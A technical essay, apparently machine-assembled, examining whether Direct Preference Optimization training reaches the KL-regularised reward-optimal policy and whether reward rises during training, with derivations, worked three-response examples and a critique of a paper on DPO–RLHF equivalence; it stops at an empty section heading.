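# Does Direct Preference Optimization reach the reward-optimal policy, and does reward rise along the way?

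## What is DPO trying to reach, and what would count as reaching it?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for an older procedure, which needed a second model to score answers and a reinforcement learning algorithm to raise the scores. DPO instead adjusts the language model directly, with the kind of loss function (a number that training reduces) used for ordinary classification. Developers adopted it widely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

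Much of DPO's reputation rests on a mathematical result. The older procedure has an explicit objective with exactly one best solution, and under ideal conditions that solution also minimises the DPO loss. Lambert therefore writes that DPO "takes gradient steps directly towards the optimal solution". This combines two claims, that training ends at the optimal solution and that it moves directly towards that solution along the way. The first could be true even if the second is false.

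### Policies, pairs and rewards

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. So for any prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over responses y, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy and write π(y | x). The probabilities for one prompt sum to one, so training can't make one response more likely without making others less likely. Theorists often assume a tabular policy, which can set the probability of each response independently apart from that constraint, as if each response had its own entry in a table. Real networks can't do this, because changing their parameters to adjust one response's probability also changes the probabilities of others.

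An item of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which one a judge preferred. One reason to collect comparisons rather than scores is that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores in early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The paper's experiments on synthetic tasks also suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons are still noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves picked the best of four responses, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time.

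The source of the responses also matters. Pairs are on-policy if the model being trained produced them, and off-policy if they came from another source, such as a fixed dataset. Coverage is how well the responses in the data include those the trained policy may produce.

Judges disagree, so a model of their choices has to be probabilistic. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), a single number for how good the response is. It assumes that response i beats response j with probability σ(r_i − r_j), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted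 choices, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of reward. The true reward is the one that generated the judges' choices. It can't be observed, and a model's estimate of it is called a learned reward.

### The two-stage method

DPO replaces a procedure that follows the pattern Ziegler and colleagues set for language models. The procedure starts from a model that can already do the task passably, usually after supervised training on good examples. This model, called the reference policy or π_ref, stays fixed while a copy of it is trained further.

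In the first stage, judges compare responses sampled from the reference policy, and engineers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, r_φ(x, y). Fitting it means adjusting its parameters φ to minimise the average of

−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. This average is small when the reward model gives high probability to the choices that the judges in fact made.

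The second stage is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. Most of these algorithms are policy gradient methods, which change the policy in the direction that most increases its expected reward, as estimated from its own samples. Early work mostly used one called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Ziegler and colleagues ran PPO on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and with only 5,000 human comparisons they obtained a model whose stylistic continuations people preferred to the original's 86% of the time. But the run also required sampling two million continuations and scoring each one with the reward model. DPO avoids this sampling and scoring by using the policy itself as the reward model, so a single round of supervised training on the preference pairs replaces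 both stages.

### The objective, and why it includes a penalty

The policy that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the single highest-reward response, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Such a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, so it loses its variety and can no longer usefully express uncertainty.

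The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = the sum over responses y of π(y | x) log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, since the weights in the sum come from the first distribution. It is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref.

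The regularised objective, J, is expected reward minus β times this divergence, averaged over prompts:

J(π) = E(r(x, y)) − β KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises departure from the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for this penalty. It keeps outputs varied, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. In their style tasks the penalty was also part of the goal, because they asked judges only about style and relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same objective for training on rewards that a program can check, such as the correctness of an answer, and notes that practical algorithms like PPO optimise approximations to it.

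### The target policy

Over all possible policies, J has a single maximiser, and there is a formula for it:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The target policy, π*, is the reference policy reweighted so that each additional β of reward multiplies a response's weight by e, or about 2.7. In discussions of DPO, "reward-optimal" normally means optimal in this sense.

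Reaching the target policy is different from maximizing reward. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference policy writes A 20% of the time. With β = 1, the weights are 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54 for A and 0.8 for B, so the target policy writes A about 40% of the time. With β = 0.25, the multiplier for A is e⁴ ≈ 55, and the target policy writes A about 93% of the time. A policy that always writes A would earn more reward than either target policy.

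| Policy | Chance of A | Expected raw reward | J if β = 1 | J if β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Target policy for β = 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Target policy for β = 0.25 | 93% | 0.93 | −0.33 | 0.62 |
| Always A | 100% | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.60 |

With β = 1, always writing the better answer scores lower on J than not training at all. Whether that is sensible depends on whether the reference policy's behaviour is worth protecting so strongly, which is a judgement made in choosing β and can't be settled mathematically. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), a theoretical study of the same objective, also warns that an algorithm can do very well on regularised reward without maximising ordinary reward.

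### A yardstick for any policy

How far is some other policy from the goal? There is an exact answer:

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*).

The proof takes three lines.

1. Take logarithms in the formula for π* and rearrange: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
2. Substitute this for r in J. The reference policy cancels, leaving J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).
3. The divergence of π* from itself is zero, so J(π*) = β log Z(x). Subtract line 2.

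With several prompts, the identity holds when both sides are averaged over them. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the identity also proves that π* is the only maximiser. In the example with β = 1, a policy that always writes A falls short of the target by its KL divergence from the target, which is −log 0.405, or about 0.90.

The result is known and uncontested. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) calls it a "standard fact", and *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proves it as a lemma and concludes that the divergence from the target falls exactly when J rises. Showing that a training run steadily reduces this divergence is therefore the same as showing that it steadily raises J. Getting closer to π* by another measure, such as the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, KL(π*‖π), or the distance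 between parameters, does not guarantee that J rises.

This standard is hard to apply because computing Z(x) means summing over every possible response, which is infeasible for real text, and the true reward is usually unknown. Researchers therefore use artificial tasks. Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as a known reward, estimated the best attainable reward at each KL divergence by reweighting a large number of samples from the reference policy, and compared their PPO-trained policies with that estimate. After two million continuations a significant gap remained, though more training largely closed it. At larger divergences the estimate became impractical to compute. Rafailov and colleagues also used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They recorded both reward and KL divergence every 100 training steps, because a slightly higher reward is not necessarily an improvement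 if the policy has moved much further from the reference.

### Endpoint and trajectory

Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from getting a model to match it, and observe that either can fail while the other succeeds. For DPO, we need to divide the problem of matching the target further.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that minimising the DPO loss achieves J(π*), the value of the target policy, given unlimited data, exact optimisation, Bradley–Terry preferences and models flexible enough to represent both the true reward and the target policy. The two-stage method also achieves J(π*) under these conditions. The result depends on each of them. For preferences that need not fit the Bradley–Terry model, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the DPO problem over a finite set of responses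 still has a unique solution, but in general no explicit formula.

Training may not end at the minimiser, because it takes a finite number of steps on a finite number of pairs, and the network may be unable to represent that policy. The gap that Ziegler and colleagues measured arose with PPO, so this problem isn't specific to DPO.

The training trajectory is the sequence of policies from the reference policy to the last checkpoint, or saved version, of the model. Shi and colleagues remark that the two methods "differ in optimization trajectories" even where they share a solution, so a proof about the solution doesn't show whether the policies in between are any good. This matters in practice because engineers stop training after a limited time, and the model people end up using is one of those in-between policies. One could ask for reward to rise at every step, which is a much stronger requirement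 than asking only that every checkpoint beat the starting model.

"Reward" also needs a definition here, because J and raw expected reward can move in opposite directions. In the table, raising the chance of A from 40% to 93% more than doubles raw reward but lowers J at β = 1 from 0.30 to −0.33. Moving back to 40% lowers raw reward and raises J, so a fall in raw reward in the middle of a run may be the policy correcting an overshoot. But any policy that earns less raw reward than the reference policy, where training starts, also has a lower J, whatever the value of β, because the penalty is zero at the start and can only subtract from raw reward afterwards. Such a policy is further from the target than the untrained model was.

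All of this assumes the true reward. In the two-stage method, PPO optimizes a version of J that uses the learned reward r_φ instead, and that version can rise while the true J falls if the reward model is wrong about the responses the policy has started to write. DPO has no separate reward model, but it has an implicit reward, β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), under which the current policy would already be the target policy. Engineers often log this quantity during training. Its margin between preferred and rejected responses measures how well the policy fits the pairs, but not how close the policy is to π*, because every policy, including the one that training started from, is optimal for its own implicit reward.

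## How does a supervised loss come to aim at a particular policy?

Every policy is the target policy for its own implicit reward, so fitting an implicit reward to the judges' choices also fits a policy. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this correspondence. Their loss contains no separate reward model or KL divergence, yet under ideal conditions its minimiser is π*, the policy that maximises J.

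### From the target policy to the loss

The derivation takes four steps.

1. Start from the formula for the target policy, π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). Researchers knew this formula before DPO but found it hard to use because of the sum in Z(x).
2. Rearrange it to give the reward, as in the proof of the yardstick identity: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
3. Substitute this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The probability that response i beats response j is then σ(β log(π*(i | x)/π_ref(i | x)) − β log(π*(j | x)/π_ref(j | x))).
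4. Replace the unknown π* with π_θ, the model in training, and choose its parameters θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the average of

−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))).

This is the reward-model loss from the two-stage method, with the implicit reward in place of the separate network r_φ. Because Z(x) cancels, computing the loss for each pair requires only four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under the policy and under the reference policy. Z(x) also cancels when judges rank several responses, and Rafailov and colleagues give the loss for that case.

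The KL penalty seems to have disappeared. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it as implicitly integrated through the reference model. To see how, write δ_π for log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x), the log-ratio that a policy gives to a pair, and δ_ref for the reference policy's log-ratio. Step 2 then gives

δ_π* = δ_ref + (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β.

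With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. So β still controls how far the policy that minimises the loss lies from the reference policy. But the loss has no term that measures the policy's divergence from the reference during training, and it doesn't depend on how the policy divides probability among responses outside the pairs.

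### What a training step does

The loss for one pair is −log σ(m), where m = β(δ_π − δ_ref) is the margin, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The gradient of this loss with respect to θ is

−β σ(−m) (∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)).

Gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so a small step on one pair widens the gap between the two log-probabilities. The preferred response can still become less likely, since both probabilities can fall while the gap widens.

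The factor σ(−m) weights each pair by the probability, under the current implicit reward, of the choice the judge did not make, so it is large when the policy fits the label badly. The weight is 0.95 at a margin of −3 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. When training starts, the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version of the method without this weight can make the language model degenerate. The formula is correct in the main text of their paper, but the appendix swaps the two responses inside σ. Lambert also derives it correctly, line by line, in *Lecture 6* of an online course on training from human feedback.

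The weights explain why training has a definite destination. Suppose many judges compare responses i and j, and a share p of them prefer i. Labels favouring i push the margin up with weight 1 − σ(m), and labels favouring j push it down with weight σ(m). The net push is proportional to

p(1 − σ(m)) − (1 − p)σ(m) = p − σ(m),

which is zero exactly when σ(m) = p. If the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, then p = σ(r_i − r_j), and the pushes balance when the margin equals the true reward gap. The data therefore convey how much better one response is through how often judges disagree about it. If every judge always preferred i, nothing would push back, and the margin would grow without limit.

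### Can implicit rewards represent every reward?

An implicit reward must have the form β log(π/π_ref), where the probabilities in π sum to one. Most reward functions don't have this form, but Rafailov and colleagues show that they can be converted to it without changing the preferences they imply or their optimal policies.

Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt: r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, as noted earlier. They also have the same target policy, because f(x) multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Finding the target policy from comparisons therefore doesn't require distinguishing between equivalent rewards.

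Theorem 1 of the DPO paper assumes that β is positive and that the reference policy gives every response to every prompt a probability above zero. Under these conditions, each class of equivalent rewards contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. The proof starts with any reward in the class and subtracts β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the class. By step 2 of the derivation, the result equals β log(π*/π_ref), the implicit reward of the original reward's target policy π*.

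Each class contains only one such reward. If policies π and π′ had equivalent implicit rewards, then π′ would equal π multiplied by exp(f(x)/β). Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so f(x) must be zero and the policies are the same.

The condition on the reference policy is mild, since a language model normally gives every possible next token a nonzero probability. A more important limit is that "some policy" in the theorem means any probability distribution over responses, even one that a particular network cannot produce. The theorem also doesn't establish that training will find that policy.

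### Why the minimiser is the target policy

A tabular policy for one prompt with finitely many responses has an adjustable number s_y, called a logit, for each response y. The probability π(y) is exp(s_y) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all responses. Then log π(i) − log π(j) = s_i − s_j, because the sum cancels. The margin for a pair is β(s_i − s_j) minus a constant, so it is linear in the logits.

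The function −log σ(m) is convex because its second derivative, σ(m)σ(−m), is always positive. Since m is linear in the logits and an average of convex functions is convex, the DPO loss is also convex in the logits. Training therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. This result doesn't carry over to the parameters of a real network, because the logits depend on them nonlinearly.

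With unlimited Bradley–Terry data, the average loss on a pair is lowest when the margin equals the true reward gap. The target policy has the right margin on every pair, so it minimises each pair's loss and hence the whole loss. How often each pair appears therefore makes no difference, as long as it does appear. In this ideal setting, off-policy pairs are as good as on-policy pairs.

Each pair's loss has a single lowest point, so any minimiser must match the target's probability ratio on every compared pair. If a chain of comparisons connects any two responses, these ratios determine all the others. Because the probabilities sum to one, the ratios then determine the whole policy, and the target is the only minimiser. Without such chains, the loss leaves part of the policy undetermined. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example for IPO, a close variant of DPO, in which judges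 compare only two of three responses. A minimiser can then give the third response any probability between zero and one.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy assigns them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and β = 1.

| Response | True reward | Reference probability | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Target probability | Implicit reward of target |
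|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.90 | 6.650 | 0.963 | 0.068 |
| B | 1 | 0.09 | 0.245 | 0.035 | −0.932 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.001 | −1.932 |

The products sum to Z ≈ 6.905, and dividing each product by Z gives the target probabilities. The last column shows the implicit reward, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the target probability to the reference probability. Each implicit reward is lower than the true reward by log Z ≈ 1.932, but the gaps are the same, with 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C. Both sets of rewards therefore give a 73% chance that judges will prefer A to B, 73% that they will prefer B to C, and 88% that they will prefer A to C.

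Before training, the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.693. If the three pairs appear equally often, the target policy has an average loss of about 0.510, the lowest any policy can achieve. The minimum isn't zero because the judges sometimes disagree. From the reference policy to the target policy, expected reward rises from 1.89 to 1.96 and J from 1.89 to 1.93.

B's probability falls from 0.09 to 0.035, even though B wins most of its comparisons with C. These comparisons determine the ratio of B's probability to C's, which rises from 9 to about 24.

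### What the argument assumes

The conclusion that the DPO loss leads to π* depends on four conditions that Shi and colleagues state: Bradley–Terry preferences, unlimited data, a model that can represent the target policy, and exact minimisation. It also depends on the two conditions of Theorem 1 and on the comparisons for each prompt linking all the responses.

The pushes on a single pair balance at a margin of log(p/(1 − p)), however the judges choose between the responses. If the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same reward that appears in J, this margin is the difference between the two responses' rewards.

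No real training run meets all of these conditions. A dataset with two responses per prompt can't link all the texts a model might write, and most pairs have a label from only one judge. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) warn against treating one judge's vote as a unanimous preference. In their formula, the target policy's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share of judges who chose the preferred response. With a single vote, the recorded α is 1, which would make the odds infinite.

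### Must the target policy favour the preferred response?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that DPO depends on a further, hidden assumption. It claims that DPO has the same objective as the two-stage method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), only if the target policy gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one (δ_π* > 0). This condition fails when the reference policy favours the worse response so strongly that the reward gap, divided by β, can't make up the difference.

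The condition often fails in practice. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of training pairs violated it. The reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20, while δ_ref had a standard deviation of about 47. The spread can be this large because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a difference in length alone can shift the log-ratio a long way. The 45.5% figure depends on the scale of the rewards. An average of 0.20 at β = 0.1 implies an average reward gap of 0.02, at which Bradley–Terry judges would choose the better response only 50.5% of the time. If the scores used in the calculation are on a smaller scale than true Bradley–Terry rewards, the real rate of violation is lower.

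Violating the condition doesn't break the derivation in the earlier example with two responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. With β = 1, the target policy raises the chance of A only from 20% to about 40%, so B remains more likely despite its lower reward, which violates the condition. The implicit rewards are log(0.405/0.2) ≈ 0.705 for A and log(0.595/0.8) ≈ −0.295 for B, which differ by 1, the true reward gap. Since 73% of judges prefer A, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1, and the policy with that margin is the target. The derivation doesn't require A to be more likely than B, because the Bradley–Terry model compares rewards, not probabilities.

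In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution "holds regardless of the sign" of δ_π* and locate the problem in the objectives instead. They argue that the DPO loss always falls as δ_π rises, so its optimum lies at infinity, while the two-stage method has a finite optimum. But the DPO optimum lies at infinity only if every label for a pair favours the same response, and their proof treats labels inconsistently. For the case where the condition holds, they use Bradley–Terry labels and find that π* minimises the loss. For the case where it fails, they shift π* slightly towards the preferred response and show that the loss falls, but they count only the labels that favour that response.

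In the example, raising the margin from 1 to 2 lowers the loss on labels favouring A from 0.313 to 0.127, but the average loss rises from 0.582 to 0.665 once the 27% of labels favouring B are included. With one-way labels, the same shift would also seem to improve on π* when the condition holds, so the difference in results comes from the labels, not the condition. Chen and colleagues had already derived the ideal optimum without any such condition. They found that it is the same for both methods and noted that it can rank the preferred response lower.

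One-way labels are a separate problem. A sufficiently flexible reward model fitted to them would also widen its reward gaps without limit. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports an argument by Azar and colleagues that learning a separate reward function provides regularisation, which limits this kind of extreme fit, and that without it DPO may settle on deterministic choices. DPO can do so whichever response the reference policy favours.

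The objection is a fair reason to question whether the target policy is desirable. A developer who collects preferences for A may not want a model that still writes B more often. But the two-stage method has the same ideal result, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and they describe it as the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. Developers can change that trade-off in either method by lowering β. In the example, the target policy favours A once β is below about 0.72. It is also unclear how much the ranking of two particular responses matters for the quality of what a model writes. Chen and colleagues measured such rankings in many models and don't advocate them as a measure of quality.

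### Do the gradients vanish?

The gradient's weight, σ(−β(δ_π − δ_ref)), depends on how far the policy's log-ratio has moved from the reference policy's. At the start of training it is one half, whether δ_ref is −50 or 50. Yang and colleagues also claim that the gradient is small when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, so that a policy can become trapped while it still ranks the pair wrongly, but this is incorrect at the start of training.

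The weight shrinks as the policy improves. When the two responses become equally likely, it is σ(βδ_ref). With β = 0.1, this is 0.38 if δ_ref was −5, but only about 0.009 if δ_ref was −47. Chen and colleagues prove a matching result about the loss. In the second case, the loss on that pair must fall from 0.693 to about 0.009 before the ranking reverses. Strongly wrong rankings are therefore hard to reverse. But when the target policy favours the rejected response, the updates from opposing Bradley–Terry labels cancel out before the ranking reverses. A policy that stops there has reached the target for that pair and isn't stuck.

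### A constrained alternative

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), aims at a different policy. They add γ times the average of δ_π over the preference pairs to J, which gives the policy direct credit for making preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. They then repeat the DPO derivation, using π_ref to approximate the unknown optimal policy in one term, and obtain the loss

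−log σ(m − γ(1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x))).

The subtracted term pushes training toward a larger margin, especially for responses that the reference policy rarely generates. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary DPO. For a response of several hundred tokens, 1/π_ref is extremely large, so the formula looks unusable at the paper's setting of γ = 0.25 unless the implementation rescales it. The paper also derives a stricter version that imposes a minimum log-ratio on every pair, but doesn't test it.

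Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO had a win rate of 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 28.9% for DPO. The difference was larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference policy by training it on rejected responses. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, CPO's length-corrected win rates were then 24% to 28%, compared with 15% to 17% for DPO. This is evidence that staying close to a poor reference policy can hurt performance. It isn't evidence that DPO aims at the wrong maximiser of J, because J has only one maximiser, and CPO gives up some of J to make preferred responses more likely.

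## Why can reward fall while the DPO loss is falling?

For a tabular policy, small gradient steps keep lowering the DPO loss and lead to π* if the comparisons link all the responses, but they don't guarantee that reward rises along the way. The loss is an average over the pairs in the data, while expected reward is an average over the responses the policy generates, so a step that lowers the loss can also lower expected reward.

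### The direction of a DPO step

Take one prompt with finitely many responses, and let s_i be the policy's logit for response i. Let w_ij be the share of all comparisons that are between i and j, and let h_ij be the current implicit reward of i minus that of j. As derived earlier, Bradley–Terry judges give this pair a net push proportional to σ(r_i − r_j) − σ(h_ij), which raises s_i and lowers s_j by the same amount. Adding up the pushes from every comparison that involves i gives

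d_i = the sum over j of w_ij (σ(r_i − r_j) − σ(h_ij)),

and gradient descent changes s_i at the rate β d_i. A response's logit therefore rises when the response wins more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and it rises faster if the response appears in many comparisons. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the same error term for any differentiable policy.

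### The effect on expected reward

A response's probability can fall even as its logit rises, because the probabilities must sum to one. If the logit of each response i changes at rate v_i, then its probability π(i) changes at rate π(i)(v_i − v̄), where v̄ is the average rate under the current policy. A response loses probability whenever its logit rises more slowly than this average.

Multiplying each change in probability by the response's reward and adding up gives the change in expected reward:

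rate of change of expected reward = β Cov_π(r, d).

This is the covariance, under the current policy, between a response's reward and the change DPO makes to its logit. The derivation uses the same two facts as the policy gradient. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the derivatives of the log-probabilities average to zero under the policy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the policy gradient step by step.

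Reward rises if DPO pushes hardest on the responses with the highest rewards, but the pushes also depend on the weights w_ij, which can be anything. To see where a negative covariance might come from, write it as a sum over pairs:

Cov_π(r, d) = the sum over pairs of π(i)π(j)(r_i − r_j)(d_i − d_j).

With two responses, there is a single term. It is positive as long as the margin is below the true reward gap, so if a tabular policy starts at the reference policy, its reward rises until it reaches the target. With three responses, the data can give a mediocre response a stronger push than it gives the best one. The term for those two is then negative, and if it outweighs the others, reward falls.

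### An example in which reward falls first

The earlier example with three responses shows this. The rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, the reference probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and β = 1. Suppose judges compare B with C so much more often than the other pairs that training fits this pair before the others have any noticeable effect.

At the start, B should beat C 73% of the time but the policy predicts 50%, so training raises B's logit and lowers C's at the same rate, and leaves A's unchanged. With the comparison of B and C given weight 1, the pushes on the logits are 0 for A, 0.231 for B and −0.231 for C. The covariance terms are −0.0187 for A and B, 0.0042 for A and C, and 0.0004 for B and C. Their sum is −0.0141, so expected reward falls.

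The margin between B and C stops growing at 1, the true reward gap. By then B's logit has risen by 0.5 and C's has fallen by 0.5. B's probability has risen by about 5.1 percentage points. C's started at only 1% and has fallen by 0.4 points, so the other 4.6 or so points of B's gain came from A, the best response. After that, the rare comparisons involving A take effect and move the policy to the target.

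| Stage | Chance of A | Chance of B | Expected reward | J | Loss on B–C | Loss on A–B | Loss on A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.090 | 1.890 | 1.890 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| B–C margin reaches 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.113 | 1.872 | 1.869 | 0.609 | 0.759 | 0.606 |
| B–C margin reaches 1 | 0.854 | 0.141 | 1.848 | 1.833 | 0.582 | 0.840 | 0.534 |
| A–B margin returns to 0 | 0.906 | 0.091 | 1.902 | 1.899 | 0.582 | 0.693 | 0.432 |
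| Target | 0.963 | 0.035 | 1.962 | 1.932 | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.365 |

The overall loss falls throughout. In the first phase, almost all of it comes from the loss on B and C, so the rising loss on A and B barely affects the total. J falls along with reward, from 1.890 to 1.833. Since J(π*) is 1.932, the policy's divergence from the target, KL(π‖π*), grows from 0.042 to 0.099. Stopping at this point would produce a model with a much lower loss than the reference policy but more than twice its divergence from the target.

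This constructed example uses an extreme ratio of comparisons, but reward can also fall at a more moderate ratio. If judges compare A with B as often as A with C, reward falls at first whenever they compare B with C more than about 6.1 times as often as each of those. At 100 times as often, reward bottoms out at about 1.859. By then the loss has completed about 96% of its total decline, so an engineer watching it would see it flatten out while reward was near its lowest. Reward then takes several times as long to climb back to its starting level as it took to fall.

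This example depends on the policy writing A 90% of the time while the data rarely include A. Something similar could happen with an off-policy dataset if other models wrote most of the responses and few of those responses resemble what the policy would write. Experiments would be needed to show whether this happens in real runs.

### Comparison with the policy gradient

A policy gradient method applied to J changes each logit in the direction that raises J fastest. For a tabular policy this direction can also be written as a sum over pairs:

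g_i = the sum over j of π(i)π(j)((r_i − r_j) − h_ij).

g_i and d_i both push on each pair according to the difference between the pair's true and implicit reward gaps, and both are zero at the target policy. But DPO passes the two gaps through the logistic function before subtracting them, and it weights each pair by w_ij, the pair's share of the data, instead of by π(i)π(j), the chance that the current policy would write both responses. Because g is the gradient of J, a small enough exact step along it raises J unless g is zero, but a step along d has no such guarantee.

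DPO's first step is approximately proportional to the policy gradient if two conditions hold. The first is that the pairs come from the reference policy. Then w_ij is proportional to π_ref(i)π_ref(j), which is also the policy gradient's weight because the policy still equals the reference policy at the start of training. The second is that the reward gaps are small, so σ(r_i − r_j) − 1/2 is close to (r_i − r_j)/4.

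In the three-response example, reward rises from the start if the pairs are drawn from the reference policy. Of the comparisons between different responses, 89% are then between A and B, 10% between A and C, and 1% between B and C. DPO's first step is within two degrees of the policy gradient, even though a reward gap of 2 isn't very small. With the skewed data, the two directions are about 110 degrees apart, so reward falls at first.

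The condition on reward gaps is needed too. Suppose a prompt has responses with rewards 100, 0 and −1, which the reference policy writes 1%, 89% and 10% of the time. Judges almost always prefer the first response to the others, but they would do the same if its reward were only 10, so their choices barely reflect the size of its advantage. With pairs sampled from the reference policy, DPO initially pushes the three logits in proportion to 0.005, 0.016 and −0.021. The second response gets a stronger push than the first, the first loses probability, and expected reward falls. The policy gradient uses the size of the reward gap, so it pushes mainly on the first response.

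After the first step, the weights also diverge, because the policy gradient's weights change with the current policy while DPO's are fixed by the dataset. When reward is lowest in the skewed example, the policy gradient would put about 95% of its weight on A and B, the pair that most needs correcting. DPO still puts nearly all of its weight on B and C, which needs no further correction.

Rafailov and colleagues described DPO with pairs sampled from the reference policy. For public datasets whose source model isn't available, they first train the reference policy on the preferred responses. This reduces the initial mismatch between the data and the policy, but it doesn't make the weights follow the policy as it changes during DPO training.

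The first step depends on the dataset in the same way in a real network, where responses share parameters. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) notes that DPO's first gradient is a plain average over the dataset's pairs. This average isn't weighted by how often the model would write either response.

### Is DPO a reweighted policy gradient?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a policy gradient method that samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one relative to the group. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that, for rewards of either 0 or 1 and without GRPO's usual clipping, DPO and GRPO add up the same differences between a successful and a failed response, but with different positive weights.

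For a tabular policy with two reward levels, the weights can't reverse the effect on reward. If every comparison is between a success and a failure and the success always wins, no success has its logit pushed down and no failure has its logit pushed up, so the covariance can't be negative. With a third reward level, the weights can reverse the effect, because B can gain from its wins over C at A's expense. In the skewed example, both methods begin by pushing the better response in each pair up and the worse one down, yet one lowers reward and the other raises it. So the equivalence is informative for tasks with pass-or-fail rewards but not very informative for graded preferences. Shen and colleagues place DPO outside the policy gradient family, arguing that it replaces the objective.

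### How the choice of pairs shapes the updates

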